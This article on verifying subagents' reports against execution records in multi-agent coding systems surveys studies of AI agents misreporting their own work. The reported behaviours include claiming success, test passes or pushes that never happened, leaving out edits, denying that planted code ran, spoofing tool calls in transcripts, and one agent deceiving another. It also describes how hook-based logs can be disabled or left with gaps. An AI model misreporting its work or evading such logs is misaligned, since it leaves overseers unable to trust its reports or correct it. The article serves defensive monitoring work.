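# Checking subagents' reports against execution records in multi-agent AI systems

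## What an orchestrator knows about a subagent's work

In a multi-agent AI system, one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task among other agents, called subagents, and combines their results. Each subagent does its part, usually in a separate conversation, and returns a written report. An agent here is a large language model that repeatedly uses tools to take actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and uses each result to choose the next action. This arrangement is now common in programming tools. In March 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) called it widely supported and linked to the documentation of seven products, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI.

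The orchestrator plans its next steps from its subagents' reports, and in most systems it has seen none of the work behind them. Checking a report means comparing its claims with an execution record, which is a log of the actions software carried out for the subagent and what each one returned.

### From brief to report

An orchestrator delegates work by giving each subagent a brief. In the Research feature that Anthropic built on its Claude models, a lead agent analyses the user's query, chooses a strategy and starts several subagents in parallel. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) lists what each subagent needs: an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for the task. The company first let the lead agent write short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the 2021 car-chip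 crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The brief also matters for checking, because it sets out what the subagent was asked to do, and nobody can tell from a report alone whether "done" covers the whole assignment.

The brief also contains most of the information a subagent starts with. In the Agent SDK, a kit for building applications on Claude, the prompt string is the only content the parent agent passes down, according to Anthropic's documentation, so the subagent doesn't receive an error message from the parent unless the prompt includes it. Claude Code adds standing material, such as project instructions and a snapshot of the code repository's status, but the subagent receives neither the earlier conversation nor the contents of files the orchestrator has already read. The exception is a fork, which starts with a copy of the whole conversation,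 though the parent doesn't see its tool calls, as with any other subagent.

The subagent then works through tool calls. A language model cannot open a file by itself, so it writes a request that names a tool and gives the arguments, such as a file path or a search term. The runtime, which is ordinary software around the model, carries out the request and adds the output to the subagent's context, the text available to the model when it writes. A tool call consists of the request, which the model writes, and the output, which the tool produces.

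A subagent's final message is its report to the orchestrator. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025), a subagent uses tens of thousands of tokens or more (a token is a word or a piece of one) and often returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. If a subagent uses 50,000 tokens, the orchestrator therefore receives a summary 2 to 4 per cent of that length.

Developers deliberately keep most of a subagent's work out of the orchestrator's context. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a page of the Codex documentation, recommends returning summaries because test logs, stack traces and exploration notes bury the requirements and decisions in the main conversation, and because a model's performance degrades as its context fills with less relevant detail. An orchestrator that read every tool output would lose much of the benefit of delegating, so a practical check has to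 run outside the orchestrator's context or bring in only the few outputs a claim depends on.

Subagents' reports inform the orchestrator's next decisions as well as the final answer. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) describes a framework that breaks a task into a tree of subtasks and gives each executable subtask an orchestrator. At every decision point, that orchestrator considers the background to its subtask, the reports returned so far and the assignments still running, then chooses whether to send out more workers, wait, or finish. A false claim can therefore do damage long before a user reads anything. If a worker wrongly reports a question as settled, for example, the orchestrator may never assign that question again.

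Agents may also rewrite a report before it reaches the user. An orchestrator in the Agent SDK may summarise a subagent's report in its own response unless the developer instructs it to keep the wording. Claude Code by default lets subagents start other subagents, down to three layers below the main conversation. If a subagent in the lowest layer runs a test, the result can reach the user through three successive reports and the main agent's answer, and only the writer of the first report saw the test's output.

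### Why the report is testimony

The orchestrator does not witness a subagent's work and receives the subagent's own account of it, which is testimony in the everyday sense. The subagent that made the tool calls also chooses which to mention, how to describe the results and how confident to sound. The sentence "the tests pass" reads the same whether the tests passed, the subagent overlooked failures, or it never ran them.

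An agent's report can be false even when the agent did the work and did not intend to deceive. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create the tables, and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program query them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, which showed that the claim was false. The agent re-examined the routine only after the user objected, and found that it discarded every piece of SQL code because each piece began with a comment.

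Yang and colleagues define unfaithful reporting as false or unsupported claims about an agent's own actions and results. They found at least one such claim in 37.24% of the 435 reports they sampled, all written by coding agents for human developers. They leave the case where an orchestrator reads a subagent's summary to future work, so the figure should not be applied to it. In both cases an agent reports on its own work, but an orchestrator may lack one safeguard, because there may be no person receiving the report who can restart the server.

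When an orchestrator asks a subagent for more detail, it gets more of the subagent's own account. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) has subagents fill in an evidence field, where they must either quote the relevant tool output verbatim, with no added conclusions, or write that no tool output is available. This makes a report far easier to check, because a program can search the record for the quoted string. Until that search is done, the quotation is as unverified as the rest of the report, since the same model wrote both. Follow-up questions also need checking against the record. Claude Code lets an orchestrator resume many kinds of subagent with their full history of calls and results, which gives the subagent a chance to correct itself, but its answer is still its own account.

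Some checks on an incoming report do not concern its accuracy. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code scans each subagent's final report before the orchestrator reads it, looking for text that imitates the program's own control messages or mentions permission settings. The orchestrator also sees a header stating that any instructions or approvals in the report are the subagent's words and carry no authority from the user. These measures guard against commands that enter the report from a web page or file. The scan would not detect a test result misstated in plain prose.

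Some designs give the orchestrator more than a report. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes an experiment on proving programs correct in which the system records each subagent's transcript, including all tool calls. The parent agent can build on that transcript instead of only the compressed debrief, either by starting a new subagent with new advice or by resuming an earlier one exactly where it stopped. *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a benchmark for orchestration, gives its main agent a tool for inspecting subagents, as well as tools for creating, running and listing them.

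*FinCUABuild* (2026) goes further by requiring the record to pass checks before work can continue. Each agent in its chain of eleven specialists hands over its product with a trace of its tool calls. The next stage starts only if the product has the required type and origins, and every call in the trace used a permitted tool and met that tool's declared contract for inputs and outputs. Otherwise, the system sends the failed contract back to the responsible agent for repair. These checks establish that the calls were allowed and well formed, but an agent can still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

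Even when the orchestrator receives only the report, a fuller record of the subagent's work often exists. Claude Code saves each subagent's transcript in a separate file and, by default, deletes it after 30 days. Codex runs each subagent in its own thread, and according to OpenAI's more recent documentation, supported clients let the user open those threads to look at progress or results.

### The record and the pointers into it

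An execution record lists the tool calls with their arguments, outputs and times. Its value for checking a report depends on who writes it. If the runtime writes an entry each time it carries out a request, a subagent's mistake in remembering or reading a result will affect its report but not the record. A list of actions that the subagent types out at the end of its work is part of the report, even if it looks just like a log.

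A citation links a claim in the report to the recorded call that is supposed to support it. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes an assistant for mine dispatchers in which every answer cites the execution trace of the subagent calls behind it. This shows a dispatcher which agents the orchestrator consulted, but the dispatcher still has to work out which call relates to which sentence. Citations on each claim remove that step. In Anthropic's Research feature, a separate agent goes through the finished text and attributes its claims to places in the source documents. These citations show a reader where to look up a fact, but not whether a given subagent ever opened the document.

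A receipt is a record of one tool call, issued and signed by the runtime or by the outside service that handled the call. The signature lets a later reader detect changes to the record.

### Six questions about a claim

A record of what an agent did does not by itself show that the agent was right. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between what happened, what influenced an outcome and what evidence supports it in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of research on tracing agents' work. They point out that a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. Applying this distinction to a subagent's report leads to six questions.

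| | Question | Can an execution record answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did the call happen? | Yes, provided the record is complete |
| 2 | Did it have these arguments? | Yes |
| 3 | Did it return this output? | Yes, if the record keeps the output in full |
| 4 | Does the report state the output correctly? | Yes, once someone compares the two texts |
| 5 | Does the output support the conclusion? | In part: the record supplies the output, and a person or a model has to judge it |
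| 6 | Is the conclusion true? | Not in general: that depends on the files, services or facts themselves |

In the database repair, a log of the session would confirm that the agent edited the code and show which lines it added. Deciding whether those lines justified the words "ensures tables exist" takes judgement. A careful reader could have doubted the claim from the log alone, since adding a call does not show that the call works. The user found that the tables were missing when they restarted the server.

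A subagent's conclusion can be true even if its report fails an early question. Tests that nobody ran may well pass, and a subagent that cites a call it never made may still be right about the code. But the orchestrator has lost the reason it was given for believing the claim. Some claims, such as "I searched the folder twice", are only about the run itself. The orchestrator can use the record to settle whether these are true, because they describe the calls that the record lists.

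### An invented example: auditing a payments module

In this invented example, an orchestrator is preparing a software release and asks a subagent to audit a payments module of 12 files. The subagent must read the code, look for any remaining use of the old `legacy_key` setting, run the tests and the linter (a program that flags suspect code), and say whether the module is safe to release. The runtime carries out the subagent's tool calls and numbers them in order.

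| Call | Action | Output or effect |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | List the module's files | 12 files |
| c2 | Read files 1–5 | Contents of files 1–5 |
| c3 | Read files 6–9 | Contents of files 6–9 |
| c4 | Search for `legacy_key` | One line from file 3 and one line from file 11 |
| c5 | Run the tests | 48 passed, 3 skipped |
| c6 | Edit file 7 | File 7 changed |

The subagent then returns its report, with citations in square brackets where it gives them:

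- All 12 files read.
- Nothing uses `legacy_key`.
- All 51 tests pass [c5].
- The linter is clean [c9].
- The module is safe to release.

The table stays with the runtime. The orchestrator, which has to decide about the release, receives the five lines of the report.

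## How agents' reports depart from what they did

The payments report misstates several calls in its table. Studies of real sessions have found the same kinds of mistake, and their counts of each kind could help decide what a checker should look for first. Most of this evidence concerns reports to human users, not to orchestrators.

### What agents get wrong

Yang and colleagues drew their cases from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions that developers recorded while working in their own repositories. They collected 395 claims from agents' reports that a user had challenged and the agent had then conceded were wrong or unsupported. By comparing each claim with the session's records, they could establish what had gone wrong in 339 cases, but not in the other 56. Two authors independently sorted the claims into eleven subtypes, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.757, where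 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Category | Subtype | Claims | What the agent gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success: 235 (69.3%) | Completeness | 110 (32.4%) | Announces that everything is done while a required part is missing |
| | Condition handling | 71 (20.9%) | Promises behaviour in a situation that the code does not handle |
| | Intermediate results as proof | 56 (16.5%) | Concludes from a real edit or a limited check that a feature works |
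| Misreported observations: 45 (13.3%) | Check outcomes | 21 (6.2%) | Gives a verdict that the check did not return |
| | Action history | 13 (3.8%) | Misstates whether or when an action happened, or what it changed |
| | Quantities | 11 (3.2%) | Gives a wrong or unsupported number |
| Faulty technical explanations: 42 (12.4%) | Causes | 25 (7.4%) | Presents a guess about a cause as established |
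| | Technical rules | 17 (5.0%) | States a false rule about how a tool or program behaves |
| Misattributed evidence: 28 (8.3%) | Object | 13 (3.8%) | Credits work on one thing to another |
| | Version | 12 (3.5%) | Credits work to a version that does not contain it |
| | Source | 3 (0.9%) | Names the wrong origin for a piece of information |

A claim can belong to more than one subtype, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

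An agent can do a lot of real work and still overstate its success. In one session, a user asked an agent to update a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into a project. The agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the main repository and reported "Done". But the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy of the repository, so the push did not update it. In another session, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see every finding. But the interface still sent its own limit of 100 with every search, so the new default did not apply. A checker that confirmed only that the calls happened would have passed both reports, because the edits, tests and push all took place.

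Misreported observations are easier to catch, since the record often contains the right answer. One agent created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, but the folder held only 10. Another listed seven places where it said it had added a tooltip, the short text that appears when a user points at a control. For one of them, a chart button, the agent had imported the shared tooltip code but never added the tooltip.

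Some commands discard evidence before the runtime can log it. An agent ran a linter and kept only the output lines containing "Checked", which left a summary of 236 files checked and no fixes applied. It reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error and showed that the same summary line can appear alongside errors. The log of the original call would have contained only the filtered line, so a checker would have needed to notice the filter in the command.

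Agents sometimes cite evidence that belongs to a different component or version, so checking a report requires comparing names and versions. One user wanted a card describing a model to show the reason for an error directly instead of in a tooltip. The agent edited a list on the Settings page and reported that the card would now show the reason, but separate code drew the card, and the agent didn't change that code until later. In another session, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" in production, but the health check it relied on listed an older version of the code.

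The category shares describe errors that a user noticed and an agent conceded, and some errors are much easier to notice than others. Someone whose server still fails after a repair will object, but few people check the count in a list of to-do files. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of all errors than of admitted ones. The cases also come from early adopters who agreed to publish their logs and worked in public repositories. Sessions may have left no log if the developer abandoned the results.

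### How often it happens

To find out how common such claims are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions, regardless of whether anyone had complained. They took one report from each session where they could and kept 435 that described work. One author compared every report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another verified the annotations. They marked a claim unfaithful if evidence contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established, but not just because a test was missing.

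The 37.24% given earlier represents 162 reports from this sample. Of these, 62 had one unfaithful claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more, so a checker who finds one has good reason to check the rest of the report. The true share within the sample could be higher, because some claims could not be resolved. The paper presents the figure as a description of the sampled reports and does not extend it to SWE-chat as a whole.

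The admitted errors came from the annotations of a larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covered 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Just over a quarter of the sessions came from SWE-chat. A language model searched each session for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and a second pass discarded episodes that the conversation did not support. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

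Inaccurate self-reports appeared in 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes, less often than broken instructions (38.33%) and misread intentions (26.95%). The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not of all agent reports, and it can't be converted into one because developers may have missed or ignored false reports. In 27.56% of the episodes with inaccurate self-reports, the agent had also violated an explicit constraint, for instance by reporting a condition as met when the file it required was missing. A checker who compares the report with the brief as well as the log may catch these violations.

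Tang and colleagues also found that misalignment became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share of episodes with inaccurate self-reports grew. A change in the mix of sessions could explain some of that growth. Inaccurate self-reports were more common among agents on the command line (26.66% of episodes) than among agents inside code editors (20.36%), and the command-line sessions fell mostly late in the period. The share also rose within each group, but neither rise was statistically significant.

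Users' accounts of delegation failures also include many cases of agents falsely describing their work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 679 cases (10.3%) in which an agent misrepresented its actions, 213 in which it misrepresented the state of its environment, and 52 in which it misrepresented the sources it cited. One user found that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but had left one unchanged.

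Benchmarks allow a stricter test because the researchers set the task and hold the complete record of it. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, then audited the final reports. They counted a report as unsupported only if it contradicted the agent's actions, the files the agent delivered or the feedback it had received. Nine of 61 reports (about 15%) were unsupported: 6 of 42 on tasks that began with an empty workspace, and 3 of 19 on tasks to improve a working agent. This rate is not comparable with the 37.24% from SWE-chat, where a claim could also fail for going beyond the evidence.

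All nine unsupported reports claimed that the work was complete, so nearly a quarter of the 40 reports that claimed completion were wrong. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that claims of completion need the closest checking.

Four of the nine said their code worked, though they had never run the final version. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output on both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. A log of an earlier successful run could make such a claim look supported. A checker can catch the problem by comparing the time of the last edit with the time of the last run.

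The agents that these coding agents delivered also misreported their work. In another set of tasks, coding agents added features to existing agent products, and 33 runs produced an agent that could be tested. In 13 of those runs, the delivered agent reported outcomes that its own logs or state contradicted. One agent said a workspace change had been applied exactly once, but the environment had recorded no local changes.

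There is less evidence from outside programming. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, told agents to copy a file to another site in a live data service and confirm that it had arrived. A separate program monitored the destination. In 23 of 56 runs without a deliberate fault, it did not find the whole file there within 30 seconds. Some tasks that missed this deadline still passed at least one common test of completion, such as accepting the agent's own report. A late copy may still arrive, since changes take time to spread between sites. But in some runs the agent gave a site's display name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the call and changed nothing, so a log of accepted calls would have appeared to support a report that the file had arrived.

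### What reports leave out

A report can mislead without containing a false claim. The payments report omits call c6, which changed file 7, so checking the report's five claims one by one would not reveal that edit.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much agents leave out of their reports, again using SWE-chat. For each session they compared the agent's stated plan, tool-call log and final report. They matched each claim in the report to at most one call and counted the calls that no claim mentioned. Across 5,115 sessions, the average report mentioned 9.4% of the calls. The median session had 59 calls and the median report had four claims, so most of the omission is ordinary compression.

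In the same study, a language model was also given each report on its own and asked to reconstruct the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading, writing or running commands. Its answers scored an average F1 of 0.202 against the logs. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of listed actions that were right with the share of real actions the list included. The amount a report left out was a poor predictor of whether the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. In sessions where that happened, reports omitted only 1.6 percentage points more of the log than in other sessions.

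Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich then asked whether a report drifts back toward the original plan when the agent has departed from it. They turned the plan P, the log L and the report R into sequences of action types. To compare two sequences they used the longest common subsequence (LCS), meaning the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order. With |P| and |R| as the lengths of the plan and the report, the two measures are:

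- Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|
- Repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Divergence is the share of the plan that does not appear in the log in the planned order. Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file and edits it twice, then reports reading, editing and testing. The log contains two of the three planned steps in order, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. The report matches all three steps in the plan but only two in the log, so repair is 3/3 − 2/3, also 1/3.

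Across 2,327 sessions the median repair score was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. The score tended to rise with divergence, with a rank correlation of 0.548, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. Some of that correlation follows from the definitions. When divergence is zero, the log contains every step of the plan in order, so a report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log, and repair cannot be positive. The analysis controlled for the lengths of the sequences, but this does not remove the link. The result is a good reason not to treat agreement with the original plan as confirmation of a report, but it is weak evidence that agents report their plans instead of their work.

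The same study tried to count false claims using a language model, which judged 35.3% of claims unsupported. The authors then coded 99 claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts, and agreed with the model on only 56% of them. The model had accepted 67% of these claims, while the authors accepted 36%. After this check, they abandoned the count and drew no conclusion from the 35.3% figure, so Yang and colleagues' hand-annotated sample is the better guide in this collection to how common false claims are.

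A program could find some of the rejected claims, because the log lacked the type of call that the claim required. In one session, the agent reported that all tests passed, but every command in the log either read files or searched the test files for text. In another, the agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but the log contained no push.

### Why agents overstate success

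Models older than the ones in these studies also made false claims about their actions. In 2025 the research organisation Transluce published an investigation of OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents admit to leaving files unread, cites 2025 work by Chowdhury and colleagues as evidence that agents claim actions they never took. This earlier work cannot be used to estimate how often current agents make such claims.

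Tang and colleagues suggest that training may explain why coding faults took up a shrinking share of complaints while inaccurate self-reports took up a growing one. Developers of coding agents use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of the outputs that earn a high score. A program can score code by running tests on it, but the honesty of an agent's account of its work is harder to measure. If the scoring favours working code and answers that sound finished, a model may learn to make its work sound finished whether or not it is.

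That trend is weak support because the growth was not significant among either editor or command-line agents. The cause of 48.17% of the inaccurate self-reports also could not be reliably determined from the logs. Every unsupported report in the AgentSWE audit claimed completion, which is consistent with the explanation but equally consistent with agents misjudging when they had finished.

Training can reward empty claims of success when a language model does the scoring. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools will return. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from a model acting as judge without making the predictions more accurate. However, it was imitating tools, not reporting on its own work. Smyth and colleagues cite research by Højmark and colleagues (2026) suggesting that reinforcement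 learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, sometimes at the expense of honesty.

Persuasive writing does not always win over a model judge. In another experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model judge the same persuasive answer to every question. The answer contained no information about the task, and it won less than 1% of comparisons. How far training rewards overstatement probably depends on how the developer scores the reports.

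The training explanation is still only a plausible hypothesis. Testing it directly would mean training the same model on the same tasks under different scoring, then comparing its reports. Yang and colleagues propose such an experiment, with feedback on individual claims, but leave it to future work. They also warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector might learn to evade it.

### Reports from one agent to another

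No known study directly measures how often subagents misreport their work to an orchestrator. Some of the sessions behind the existing figures involved subagents, but the studies did not score the subagents' reports separately. Tang and colleagues treated subagents' output as part of the parent agent's turns. Smyth and colleagues let agents delegate but judged only the work that the main agent delivered.

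The closest evidence comes from a small study of a live platform with 19 autonomous agents, where a coordinating account announces repairs to the others. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) took the ten announcements that described a specific code change and looked for each change in the file named. Four of the ten failed this check, but Lei and Lei report that two of those changes were in other files and a third was in a file of the right name in another folder. They could not reproduce their verdict on the fourth. They were checking their own system, and one of them operated the account that made the announcements. The study illustrates how an announcement can point a reader to the wrong file, but it does not provide a usable error rate for subagents.

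*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a much higher rate in a simulation where one agent had something to gain. This agent told a second agent the values of several targets. The second agent chose first, based on those values, and the first agent then picked from what was left. The first agent misreported the values in 72 of 128 reports, most often by stating a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2. The result shows that agents can deceive each other with small, believable misstatements. It does not show how often they do so when reporting on delegated work, because an ordinary subagent is not competing with its orchestrator for a prize.

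The kinds of error in the table probably also occur in subagents' reports, because similar models write them after using similar tools. The rates are harder to guess. A subagent often has a narrower task and so fewer chances to claim too much, but a report that has to be short has less room for qualifications.

A false report does further damage only if the orchestrator believes it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) studies this misplaced trust, including whether a model that summarises documents with a subagent's help warns the user when the subagent's report is unreliable. Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

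The orchestrator can also introduce an error by turning a subagent's tentative finding into a definite claim. Yang and colleagues describe a session in which an agent was trying to find out why a program played no sound. A subagent suggested that one audio component might not be receiving a signal. The agent's final report stated as fact that the component carried no audio, although nothing in the session had isolated it as the cause.

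## Recording a subagent's actions outside its control

In the payments audit, the runtime kept the record. Developers of real systems can record a call at several points between the model and the file or service the call affects, but no single point captures everything.

### Five places to record a call

Suppose a subagent asks to run a project's tests. The agent program, such as Codex or Claude Code, may run one logging script before the tests start and another when the output comes back. It also saves the conversation, including the output, as a transcript. The tests may change files through the operating system or send requests to an outside service.

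| Capture point | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Messages, tool requests and the outputs the model received | Effects that no output mentions |
| Hooks (logging scripts) | Arguments before a call and output after it | Tools that do not trigger hooks, and calls made while a hook is broken or switched off |
| Runtime | Each request it carries out and the full output | What a command does without printing it |
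| Operating system | File changes, including those that no command names | The reason for a change, and anything on another machine |
| Outside service | Requests that reach it and what it does with them | Everything that happens elsewhere |

A transcript is the easiest record to obtain, since agent programs already save one, and it is the best evidence of what was in the model's context when it wrote its report. But OpenAI's *Hooks*, a page of the Codex documentation, warns that the transcript format may change, so an update could cause a program to misread transcripts. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, Claude Code writes its transcript with a delay, so a checker that opens the file as soon as a subagent finishes may miss the latest messages. Smyth and colleagues also note that investigators have found agents spoofing tool calls in transcripts. A checker therefore needs a second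 record to compare with the transcript.

Hooks can supply a record that the subagent doesn't control. A hook is a script that the agent program runs automatically at a fixed point, such as just before or just after a tool call. Codex gives the script the tool's name, its arguments and an ID for the call, and adds the output once the call has finished. But Codex hooks cover only the simpler shell commands, and they miss web searches and some other built-in tools. A missing entry counts against a subagent's claim only if the logger would have captured that kind of call. For example, if a Codex subagent reports that it searched the web, a hook log with no such search neither confirms nor refutes the claim.

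Claude Code triggers hooks on every tool call except the one that ends a conversation. It uses separate events for successful and failed calls, so a developer who logs only the successes will have no record of the failed test runs and rejected edits that a subagent's report may have omitted or downplayed.

A hook log can also have gaps because the hook failed. If a logging script crashes or takes too long, Claude Code normally lets the tool call go ahead, although a developer can set it to block the call. Codex skips any new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it, so a small edit to a hook's settings can interrupt the log. Hook settings may be in the project folder, where the subagent often has permission to edit files. Both programs let an administrator install hooks that a project's settings cannot switch off, which is safer for a record meant to check the agent.

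A developer who controls the runtime can record tool calls there and avoid the gaps in hook coverage. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, provides a common format. Each tool request has an ID, a name and arguments, and the matching response has the same ID and the result. Recording this message history is optional, so a team could trace every model call and collect token counts without saving the tool outputs it would need to check a doubtful report.

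### Effects that a list of commands misses

Even a complete log of commands and outputs may leave out what a command did. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, using a quirk of Python. When a program imports a module, which is a file of reusable code, Python may search the current folder before its standard library. A local file with the same name as a library module then "shadows" it, meaning that Python loads the local file instead.

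The researchers gave agents an ordinary data-processing task in a folder that contained such a file. The file's code wrote a harmless marker to the disk and then loaded the genuine module, so the task still worked. In half of the trials, the file had the name of a module that programmers usually import directly, and in the rest it had the name of one that other libraries load in the background. Fifteen models attempted the task three times under each condition, for 90 trials in all.

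The test platform logged the agents' text, commands and outputs, with the time of each command. A separate monitor outside the agents' environment recorded every file created, changed, deleted or renamed in the folder and at the marker's location. The researchers could tell which command had triggered the planted code by comparing the two records.

The planted code ran in 62 of the 90 trials. When other libraries loaded the module in the background, the code ran in 39 of 45 trials, though agents had written an import of that module in only 8. In most of these trials, the agent's commands opened a data file with a normal library and did not name the module that Python would load.

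Of the agents' 62 final reports from trials in which the code ran, only 13 mentioned the security issue, and 3 of those denied that the code had run. The independent audits had recorded 2, 6 and 19 runs in those three trials. In the trial with 19 runs, an agent using the model GLM-5.3 claimed that the file had never run. The three denials may have been honest mistakes, but an orchestrator that relied on the reports would have taken a security incident for a near miss.

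Inspecting the folder only at the end would also have been unreliable. Agents had deleted the marker in 6 of the 62 trials and overwritten it in 4, and only the monitor's history showed that it had once been there. In another trial, an agent saved its own report at the marker's location, which made it look as if the planted code had run. The researchers checked the command history and found that it had not. They counted the code as having run only when both records confirmed it.

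The trials used one simple agent program and a deliberate trap, on machines without network access, so the rates do not carry over to ordinary work. Three denials are also too few to estimate how often agents make them. The planted code's effect was easy for the monitor to detect, but a monitor that records changes to files would have logged nothing if the code had only read a private file.

When a subagent acts on another machine, the service there may hold the only record of the effect. That record needs to include what changed as well as which requests arrived, because a service can accept a call that changes nothing, as the data service sometimes did in the file-copying runs described earlier.

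### What to keep for each call

A checker can use an entry only if the entry identifies the call and preserves the result. The table shows a full entry for c5, the test run in the payments audit, with some invented details.

| Field | Entry for c5 | Why a checker needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Call ID | c5 | To pair the request with its output and find the call that a report cites |
| Run and agent IDs | Release run 12, audit subagent | To separate this subagent's calls from those of other agents |
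| Tool | Shell | To see what kind of action took place |
| Arguments | The exact test command and its folder | To notice if the command ran only some of the tests or filtered the output |
| Raw output | All the text the tests printed | To compare the reported result with the actual one |
| Status | Finished, exit code 0 | To separate completed calls from failed, blocked or interrupted ones |
| Time | Started 14:02:10, ended 14:03:25 | To put calls and edits in order |
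| Version of the object | A fingerprint of the module's files when the tests began | To see whether the result still applies to the current files |

The file version is easy to overlook. In the payments audit, c6 changed file 7 after the tests ran, so the test results are for an older version of the code. A logger can detect this by saving a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) before each test and after each edit. The latest commit ID is less reliable because it stays the same until someone commits the edit. The fields that OpenAI documents for Codex's tool hooks include neither a time nor a file version, so the logging script has to add both.

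Recording each call before and after it runs makes its status clearer. If the first entry has no matching second entry, a rule may have blocked the call, something may have interrupted it, or the second hook may have failed. The call ID identifies which entries belong together. Their order is not reliable for this because Claude Code can run calls in parallel, and a short call may finish before a longer one that started earlier.

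A hook in Codex can rewrite a command before it runs or replace its output before the model receives it, so a tool call's arguments and output can each have two versions. A log should record the arguments the model requested and those the runtime used, as well as the output the tool produced and the text the model received. Otherwise, a checker might flag a subagent for misreporting a result when the subagent had accurately described the only version it received.

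An accurate record of a call can still be changed later. Wang and colleagues treat how a record is produced and how well it is protected from modification as separate properties. In their survey of 71 works, they found little reporting of tamper-evident records. Short of signing each entry, the simplest precaution is to store the entries where the subagent has no write permission.

### Joining subagents' sessions to the run

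Agent programs often store subagents' sessions separately, so a checker who opens only the orchestrator's transcript cannot tell whether a subagent read nine files or none.

To measure how much of a set of files the agents had read, Smyth and colleagues had to collect the records of each subagent's session, which the command-line programs they tested stored in different ways. They added each subagent's file-reading calls, with the outputs, to the transcript of the whole run. Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs without being told to, and GLM-5.3 delegated in 74 of 100. Without the subagents' records, many of those reviews would have looked less thorough than they were.

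In a further experiment, they required agents to delegate in 600 runs and confirmed that they had captured the session and file reads of at least one subagent in every run. A checker can apply a stricter test by matching each delegation in the orchestrator's transcript to a captured session. If a session is missing, the record is incomplete, and the checker should not treat the absent calls as work the subagent failed to do.

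How a logger links the sessions depends on the program. In Claude Code, hooks run inside subagents and receive the ID and type of the subagent that made the call. In Codex, a subagent's hooks receive the session ID of its parent, which identifies the run but is not enough to show which of several subagents made the call. When a Codex subagent finishes, another hook receives the subagent's ID and the location of its transcript, if there is one, so the logger can fetch that file and label the calls in it. If subagents start their own subagents, the logger has to repeat this at each level and record which agent started which.

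The moment a subagent finishes is also the best time to save its report. In both programs, the hook for that event can receive the subagent's last message directly. Anthropic recommends this over reading the message from the transcript, which may be out of date. The saved copy keeps the subagent's own wording even if the orchestrator later rewords it in a summary.

After joining the sessions, the logger should keep the agent ID on every call. Smyth and colleagues wanted to know whether any agent in a run had read a file, so they could combine all the reads and count each file once. Checking one subagent's claim requires searching only that subagent's calls. The payments subagent reported reading all 12 files, but its calls show that it opened only files 1 to 9. If another subagent in the same run had opened files 10 to 12, a combined list without agent IDs would appear to confirm the claim.

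### LEDGER: from a log to a map of evidence

Even a complete record is hard to use when it contains hundreds of calls. *LEDGER* (Layered Evidence and Decision Graphs for Execution Review; Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that links the claims in an agent's final answer to the recorded work behind them. The system runs beside an ordinary Codex session and reads the records Codex produces, so the working agent does not have to describe its own steps.

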